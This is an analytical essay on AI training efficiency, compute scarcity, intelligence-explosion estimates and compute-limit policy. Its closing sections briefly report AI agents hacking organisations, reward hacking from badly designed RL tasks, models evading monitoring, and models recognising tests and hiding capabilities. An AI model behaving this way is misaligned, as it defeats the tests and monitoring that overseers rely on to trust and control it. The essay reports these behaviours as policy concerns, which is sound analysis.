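The balance between compute and labour is very different when a lab can trust an idea only after a large test. A test at 0.1% of a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or nearly $140,000 at $2 an hour. That is more than fifty times the labour cost of a 1% gain in the speedrun. A lab that needs many such tests will run short of chips long before it runs short of people to design the tests, unless its researchers become much better at predicting the results.

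## How labs with less compute gain efficiency

Some of the best-known compute savings in AI training came from developers with far fewer chips than the leading companies. This has encouraged a rival explanation, that labs short of compute are forced to use it efficiently, while labs with plenty can waste it. If so, compute-poor labs should find more savings than one would expect from their budgets.

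Epoch AI gives a version of the argument based on risk. A radically new design may save a lot of compute or ruin the run. A final run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a large lab has good reason to stay with a proven recipe. A failed run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $4 million. But $4 million can be as large a share of a small lab's budget as $140 million is of a large lab's, and the large lab can try the risky design in a $4 million run first. The argument therefore needs evidence of what compute-poor labs have actually done.

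### DeepSeek's methods

The usual example of an efficient model from a lab with less compute is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then trained further to make R1. It is known for efficiency largely because of its attention design, small experts and use of 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the data a model must store about earlier tokens. With ordinary attention, V3's 128 heads would each store 256 numbers per token in every layer, or 32,768 per layer. Multi-head latent attention stores about 57 times fewer, a compressed list of 576 numbers from which the heads derive what they need. Multi-query attention stores even less but can reduce accuracy. Both methods mainly save inference compute.

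Fine-grained mixture-of-experts splits each expert into several smaller ones. If a layer has 16 experts and the router picks two for each token, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting every expert into four and picking eight of the 64 takes the same computation but allows about 4.4 billion combinations, so the experts can specialise more narrowly. Most of DeepSeek-V3's layers have 256 small experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, and one more that every token uses. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

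Training with 8-bit numbers saves time and memory but not FLOP. Most developers used 16 bits for the main matrix multiplications. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but rounding errors may accumulate over a long run. DeepSeek trained a model with about 230 billion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens in each format, and the losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. If about 21 billion parameters were active, each run took roughly 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of V3's final run. A lab that was really short of compute would have struggled to run such a test.

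DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at a cost of $5.6 million. By the six-FLOP rule, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two successors, whose compute follows from the same rule:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
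| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3. Before reinforcement learning, it beat V3.2, an updated V3 of the same size, on 17 of 24 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, though it did worse on some coding and mathematics. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training together, so the share that came from algorithms can't be worked out from this result. V4-Pro took three times as much compute to train as V3, and its clearest saving is when it is run. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2 and stores a tenth as much attention data.

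DeepSeek also encountered problems in the V4 runs that it had not learned to handle from smaller runs. The loss repeatedly jumped, and restarting from an earlier point did not prevent further jumps. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies, but it does not fully understand why they work.

The best evidence that scarcity influenced DeepSeek is its work on moving data between chips. Nvidia built the H800 for China after the first US export controls and gave it slower connections than the H100. Connection speed matters for mixture-of-experts models, which spread their experts over many chips. For V4, DeepSeek wrote a program that transfers data for one group of experts while the chips run computations for another, which makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines without it. A company with faster connections would have had less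 reason to write it. But this shows only that scarcity affects which savings a lab looks for, not that it leads the lab to find more. DeepSeek also published the program, so labs with more chips can use it too.

### Amodei's reply

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argued that V3 fit the existing trend in training costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. The leading US models were roughly a year old, so a new model of the same quality should have cost three to four times less to train. V3 was also less capable than those models, a difference he put at about 2x in compute. Together, these two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than the US models at an ordinary rate of progress.

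Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, which is slightly worse than the trend. Outside estimates of catch-up efficiency since then have mostly been above 4x a year, which makes V3 look even less exceptional.

Although V3 was on the trend, DeepSeek's methods may still have improved efficiency, since the trend consists of such improvements. Amodei called V3 a real innovation and singled out its handling of attention data and its mixture-of-experts design. His argument is better evidence against the idea that scarcity made DeepSeek unusually fast than against the value of its methods. He had an interest in the matter, though, because he headed a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. Outsiders also cannot check what Sonnet cost.

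Amodei's other argument is a stronger objection to the scarcity view. According to press reports that he could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. V3's final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have occupied all those chips for 56 hours, or 0.6% of a year. If the reports are right, the run used little of DeepSeek's compute and left plenty for experiments. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its US rivals and that export controls were not the main reason for its innovations.

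### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, whose main track is run on eight H100 chips, is a better test of what developers can find with little compute. Contestants on that track start from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the shortest time (METR, 2026).

The NanoGPT speedrun record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to three minutes by January 2025 and, after a pause, to 2 minutes 20 seconds in autumn 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In May 2026, three students in a Yale class reached 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, as one of them recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). Such a run takes 0.18 chip-hours, or about 36 cents at $2 an hour. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the FLOP per run fell about as fast as the time,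 so most of the speedup came from reducing computation.

Most of the savings, however, came from outside the contest. METR classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Methods taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing methods 3.0x and inventions made in the contest 1.6x. Contestants became more inventive over time, with only one of the first 20 records based on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

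Prime Intellect, an AI company, let AI agents do about 10,000 runs of a version of the speedrun. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but even with that many runs, they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records set by humans to keep improving.

#### Muon, from eight chips to a trillion parameters

The one invention among the first 20 records was Muon, the optimizer that adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. Let M be a running average of the gradient for that matrix. Any matrix can be written as

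M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of M in each direction. In a gradient, a few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces M with U Vᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal to 1, so that the weaker directions also affect what the model learns.

Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales M down to get a starting matrix X and repeats the following step five times:

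X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X

Each step changes a strength s to 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then fluctuates between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1 for training.

According to its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, Muon improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35. It was unclear whether it would work in large models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reports tests at Moonshot AI in which the original version's advantage shrank as models and datasets grew. In a model with 800 million parameters, some parameters became so large that they probably limited its performance in long runs. The team fixed this by adding weight decay, which AdamW already had but Muon's inventors had left out.

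The team also found that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to a parameter was proportional to 1/√max(A, B), so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones could become unstable. Multiplying each update by 0.2 √max(A, B) made the changes about as large as AdamW's. With both corrections, Muon needed 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same performance, a gain of 1.9x.

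The table below shows Muon's use from the contest to two of the largest open models. Its estimates use the six-FLOP rule and assume a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, 124 million parameters | under 10¹⁹ | under 6 | Muon sets a record |
| Moonshot's test, 800 million parameters | 5 × 10²⁰ | 330 | Weight decay corrects a flaw |
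| Moonlight, 3 billion active parameters | 10²³ | 71,000 | Muon works throughout a long run |
| Kimi K2, 32 billion active parameters | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | Muon trains a model with a trillion parameters |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49 billion active parameters | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 million | DeepSeek adopts Muon |

A contestant could therefore find Muon with a few chip-hours per run, and a university could have afforded the run that exposed its flaw. To prove that Muon worked, Moonshot needed a moderate amount of compute, though far less than the leading labs have. Training Moonlight alone cost about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which is a lot for a university department but only 0.1% of the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

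Moonshot's success with Muon also depended on its software and model. *Dion3* (2026) attributes that success partly to luck, because the training software of the time happened to divide matrices among chips in a way that suited Muon. Later versions dropped that method. Kimi's fine-grained experts also kept most matrices small, which limited the extra computation. A lab with different software or a different model could have tried Muon and concluded that it was too slow.

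The size of Muon's gain at scale remains uncertain. Moonshot's 1.9x is much larger than the 1.1x that Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW in mixture-of-experts models at up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, about 35 times the largest run by Wen and colleagues. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and improved with larger batches, whereas AdamW did not. Larger batches let more chips work on a run at once, so Muon, which came from a contest run on eight chips, may be most useful to the labs with the largest clusters.

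### Three ways to make up for less compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered how a lab might compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The smaller lab can invent better methods faster, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only faster invention can take it past the leaders. The other two help it catch up, after which it needs fewer inventions of its own to move ahead. Any of the three reduces the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one.

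Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute innovate faster than rivals that run more experiments and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for cost of living.

Labs with less compute can copy advances quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, although DeepMind had disclosed little about its design. The copy scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for the original, and used perhaps half the compute. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. But a copying lab must still find out what works and then spend months on a new training run, while the leaders keep improving their own models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI both spend much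 more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still need to do their own testing even when they learn from others. The leaders can also copy these labs, especially those that publish their methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

Epoch AI considers distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, the most helpful of the three for a compute-poor lab, probably worth several times more compute, though not ten times. Distillation doesn't require much text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Distillation works less well when the student model is too small. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A lab also needs its own reinforcement learning to build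 broad reasoning ability, and the leading labs can withhold their best models.

Some observers think even this overstates the effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from leading models are a good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs were six to seven months behind US labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the US labs. Following includes distillation, copying proven methods, stealing secrets, and buying training data or practice tasks a few months later at lower prices.

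The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. IFP estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, that should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months, 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of √16, or 4. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of "several-fold", but both estimates draw on the same R1 experiments, so they are hardly independent.

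Assessments of individual models give similar lags. DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Chris McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint US and UK government assessment placed K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned US chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from US labs. If the accusation is true, K3's short lag is partly due to more compute and better training data than Moonshot could get legally, and efficient methods account for less of it.

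### Gains that outsiders cannot count

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese innovations spread to US labs and that US innovations far outnumber them. Inventions are hard to count, though, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods in detail, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep most of theirs secret. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds gains, often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Ten secret gains of 1.2x would multiply to 6.2x, more than three times Moonshot's figure for Muon, and a count of published methods would miss all of them. The leading labs may also have had their own versions of Muon or latent attention before anyone published those methods.

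Muon shows that a valuable method can be found with little compute, whatever methods the leading labs keep secret. One example cannot show how often this happens. Barnett's study suggests that it is fairly common among published methods, but the secret ones may differ.

The lag indirectly reflects secret gains, because these still improve the leaders' models. If compute-poor labs invented much faster than their rivals, they should be closer behind than their compute and distillation can explain. They aren't on IFP's figures, which give an expected lag of 6.5 months (13 minus 6.5), almost exactly the lag that ChinaTalk reports. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the reported lag for models that US labs use internally before release, which would make the Chinese labs slightly less efficient than expected.

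This test depends heavily on the value of distillation. If distillation is worth only three months, Chinese labs must have made up the other 3.5 months in another way. At IFP's conversion rate, that is about 2.1x in compute. They could have made it up through their own inventions, by copying US methods, or by using more chips than IFP counted.

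## What the argument implies for forecasts and compute limits

The labs made all these efficiency gains while their computing capacity was growing fast. Forecasters want to know how quickly efficiency would improve if a treaty or chip shortage stopped that growth while AI systems took over the research. Progress should slow down if it depends on abundant compute, but if it depends mainly on labour, a huge number of AI systems doing research might speed it up even without new chips.

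### A feedback loop without new chips

A software intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by better algorithms and data, with a roughly constant stock of chips. AI systems that do AI research find better methods, which let the same chips run more of these systems or smarter ones. Those systems then find still better methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that this loop could overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

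Most models of the loop depend on a single parameter:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If doubling the research inputs doubles efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. The threshold for an explosion is 1, which follows from the formula for progress that Whitfill and Wu use, θ · A^φ · F^λ, where A is the quality of methods and F is research effort. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

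growth rate of A = θ · A^(φ − 1) · F^λ

When this rate is steady, r equals λ / (1 − φ). Once AI does all the research, F rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). The growth rate increases over time if φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently, if r is above 1.

Small differences in r near the threshold greatly change the pace of efficiency gains. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes one year and researchers never duplicate each other's work. If r is 1.25, each further doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and ten doublings take about six years in total. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and ten doublings take about 25 years.

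### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for Epoch AI in two ways. When they used the number of published papers as the research input, the central estimate for language models was above 1, but the uncertainty was very large. Their other estimate used OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and efficiency about threefold. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending. With natural logarithms of the growth factors, this gives

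r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This figure describes a period when compute and labour both grew. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and it has a weight of 0.33. The relevant value of r then falls by two thirds, to about 0.32.

The rate of efficiency progress and the weight on compute are both uncertain, so the table repeats the calculation with Ho's later guess of 10x a year and with the weight of 0.45 that Tadepalli uses.

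| Efficiency gain per year | Weight on compute | r with growing compute | r with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3x | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 10x | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 10x | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With fixed compute, r passes the threshold only if efficiency progress is fast and compute has the lower weight. Even that value of r may be too high, because the inputs probably also grew faster in the years when efficiency rose tenfold. But OpenAI also benefits from research at academic labs, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than its own. Counting those inputs would raise r.

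Other forecasters are more sceptical. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Phil Trammell, in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that r leaves out the limits on doing research in parallel. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must design, build and test each improvement before starting on the next. A million AI researchers would also have to wait for one another's results.

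### Davidson's correction for growing training runs

Scale-dependent gains, which grow with the size of the training run, can make r look too high. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts is worth 1.1x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x at 10²⁵. A company that adopts the design and then trains much larger models will record a 4x gain, but part of that gain comes from the additional compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a new method could not become more valuable in this way.

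To remove the effect, Davidson tests the new methods at the old scale. He returns to his imaginary lab, whose flagship models took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026:

| | Usual method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3x | 2.5x |

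Growth rates are logarithmic, so the correction multiplies r by ln 2.5 / ln 3.3, which lowers it by about a quarter.

Davidson concludes that scale dependence is probably not a significant drag on an intelligence explosion. That is reasonable if r is well above 1, since the correction would only lower an r of 2 to 1.5. But it would lower the highest fixed-compute estimate given above from 1.2 to 0.9, which is less than 1.

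Davidson's conclusion also depends on his guess that companies measure progress by comparing new methods with fairly recent ones, perhaps every few months. If training compute triples each year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, which leaves little room for the gain to grow. The effect is much larger when the comparison goes back further. Measured against the LSTM, efficiency between 2017 and 2025 grew only about half as fast with fixed training runs as with growing ones. Davidson's reassurance therefore applies more to figures from inside the companies than to outsiders' estimates of r, many of which use long historical trends.

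Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data behind such comparisons. His correction requires the scaling curve of the old methods and the performance of the new methods in a run as large as the old flagship. In his example, that run would take a third of the compute used for the 2026 flagship. A lab could save most of that run's compute by training several smaller models with each set of methods and checking whether the gain changes with size.

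### Why Epoch AI is more sceptical

Anson Ho gives scale dependence more weight in his February 2026 article for Epoch AI. Most models of an intelligence explosion treat efficiency gains as the product of research effort, sometimes including compute for experiments. If many of the gains came from using a few old inventions in larger runs, these models overstate the contribution of research effort. But Ho accepts that most estimates of r assumed efficiency progress of only about 3x a year, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have. On balance, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

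Ho and Davidson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ho focuses mainly on the long historical record, while Davidson asks how a company would compare this year's methods with last year's.

Better data could weaken Ho's objection. If most recent gains came from data, as he suspects, AI researchers might keep making progress on a fixed supply of chips by designing better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. But the benefits of such data may also depend on scale, and nobody has published measurements that settle this.

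Forethought adds that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, past progress is a poor guide to what AI systems doing research would find at a scale nobody has reached. If they take over research when training runs use 10³² FLOP instead of 10²⁷, they might find many useful methods that do nothing in today's models, even if compute stops growing at that point. This is a reason for greater uncertainty but hardly evidence that such methods exist.

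#### Forecasts that tie progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* forecasts AI's time horizon using a model in which efficiency progress depends on compute for experiments. The time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. In the model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, AI would reach a one-month time horizon seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the past trend implies.

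The researchers compared models of different sizes in two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at the same rate in both, although the families use different algorithms. This is weak evidence against scale dependence, because a method whose benefits grow with scale should make the time horizon rise faster with compute. But both families are fairly similar Transformers, so the comparison could easily miss such an effect.

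Anthropic's recent acceleration is harder to reconcile with the forecast, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The forecast could still be right if Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster than before.

### The experiments Epoch AI wants

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what existing data can show about r. They propose experiments instead:

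- Train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to measure how much of the progress comes from data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve efficiency.
- Test new methods at several scales, to learn how reliably results from small runs predict those from large ones.

Assigning compute budgets at random would address a problem with nearly all the evidence about compute-rich labs, which is that these labs also attract excellent researchers. Ten times the compute should raise research output about 2.8-fold if the weight on compute is 0.45, and 4.7-fold if it is 0.67. However, researchers differ greatly in skill and luck, so a trial with only a few of them might not distinguish between these two results.

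Scale is also a problem. A university could run such a trial with small models, but the result might not apply to a lab preparing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organisations could test methods at that scale. One commenter on the article doubted that the experiments were feasible at all and would rather study the obstacles to automating AI research, such as models' need for huge amounts of data and their inability to keep learning after training.

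### Limiting research compute

These questions became more urgent for policymakers in 2026, after AI agents hacked several organisations. Amodei called on all frontier labs to slow down, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. One way to slow down would be to limit the compute labs use for research.

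If the rate of progress is proportional to research compute to the power 0.45, halving that compute slows progress to 0.5^0.45, or about 73% of its former rate. This assumes that research labour stays the same, the lab doesn't get better at choosing experiments, and the exponent still holds after a large cut. The labour assumption is doubtful when AI agents do much of the work, because they run on chips too. The table shows how the answer changes if the agents also lose compute, or if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. The middle column uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute.

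| Research compute that remains | Progress if labour is unaffected | Progress if labour is a poor substitute | Progress if AI does all the labour and loses the same share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 67% | 50% |
| 25% | 54% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 35% | 18% | 10% |

Tadepalli argues for such limits. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so additional compute becomes more valuable and the lab has a strong incentive to buy it. With his exponents, a lab whose researchers become four times as productive should also use four times as much research compute, and progress then speeds up fourfold. If the law keeps research compute constant, progress speeds up only by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

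He applies the same reasoning to Anthropic. If the lab increased research compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, 45% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI came from the additional compute. AI's share of the total would then fall from 80% to 44%.

But Tadepalli infers this increase from what would have been profitable. Anthropic might have increased research compute by less, since it would have had to buy scarce chips or take them from paying customers. The argument for a limit requires only that labs would use additional compute productively if they could get it, so it doesn't depend on the exact share.

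Even a strict compute limit would not affect some research. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s. A limit would be more effective against ideas that labs must test at large scale before trusting them.

#### A 15% cap

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have worked out how companies could apply a limit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company follow these steps:

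1. Record every job that runs on its chips, along with the user, the model and the chip-hours.
2. Convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. Publish the share of compute that goes to each purpose, after an independent auditor has checked it.
4. Use no more than 15% of its compute for research that increases capabilities, and move the rest to customers and safety research.

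They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute, so the cap would cut that share by a factor of about 4.3. By Tadepalli's formula, progress would slow to 52% of its former rate if labour were unaffected.

A cap on the share of compute spent on research does not stop research compute from growing. If a company's total compute quadruples each year, 15% of the total will equal its original research compute after about 13 months. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent disaster, and they want governments to use the delay to prepare stronger rules.

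Classifying the jobs would be difficult. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit they cannot define this category precisely. A company could also train on its customers' conversations, which would make part of the compute for serving customers an input for research, so their example lists such conversations separately.

### Laws that count FLOP

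Existing rules mostly depend on the compute used to train a single model, which is easier to define than research compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train.

Efficiency gains make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years. At tenfold a year this takes one year, and at 60-fold about seven months. Distillation makes it even easier to match a model with less compute.

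Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large AI developers, according to IT之家. Sam McCandlish called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point and said that relying on it alone meant the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The lower threshold would cover many more models, but even it might soon be too high. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its coverage could depend on how much reinforcement learning followed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Limiting the rule to large developers would spare small companies, but it would also exempt any that had a very capable model.

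International agreements face a similar problem. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish new algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors may have to monitor much smaller clusters. Nesov's caveat that Anthropic's largest models may exceed that figure makes this less alarming, but a country or company might not need to match them to build a dangerous model.

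Scale dependence makes a hard cap on training compute more effective than this suggests. A hard cap forbids larger runs, whereas a threshold such as SB 53's still allows them. Forethought points out that under a cap, developers could not benefit from methods that work only in larger runs. Efficiency would then improve more slowly than its historical trend, and governments would have less reason to restrict research on algorithms. One proposed treaty includes both a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and such restrictions, on the expectation that the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold a year.

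The opposite policy looks less promising. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. But as the runs grow, the benefits of scale-dependent methods become so large that even careless researchers would notice them.

#### Testing what models can do

Anthropic's leaders argue that regulators should also look at models' capabilities. McCandlish accepts that compute is still essential to AI research, but he wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Kaplan similarly argues against using pretraining loss as a common speed limit, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He recommends testing trained models, including their ability to evade monitoring, and having outside auditors work inside the companies. He also suggests that labs wait before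 using a new model to develop its successor.

Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. In Anthropic's automated tests, recent models with more pretraining behaved somewhat better. The misaligned behaviour score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Part of that improvement may not be real, because larger models are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

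The same problem weakens capability tests as a basis for law. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, and a developer might not look for abilities that would bring stricter rules. Testing also can't start until the model exists, and by then someone could have stolen it or the lab could have used it for research. A regulator can learn the planned compute before training starts, so compute is still useful for deciding which models need testing, provided the threshold is low enough and falls as efficiency improves.
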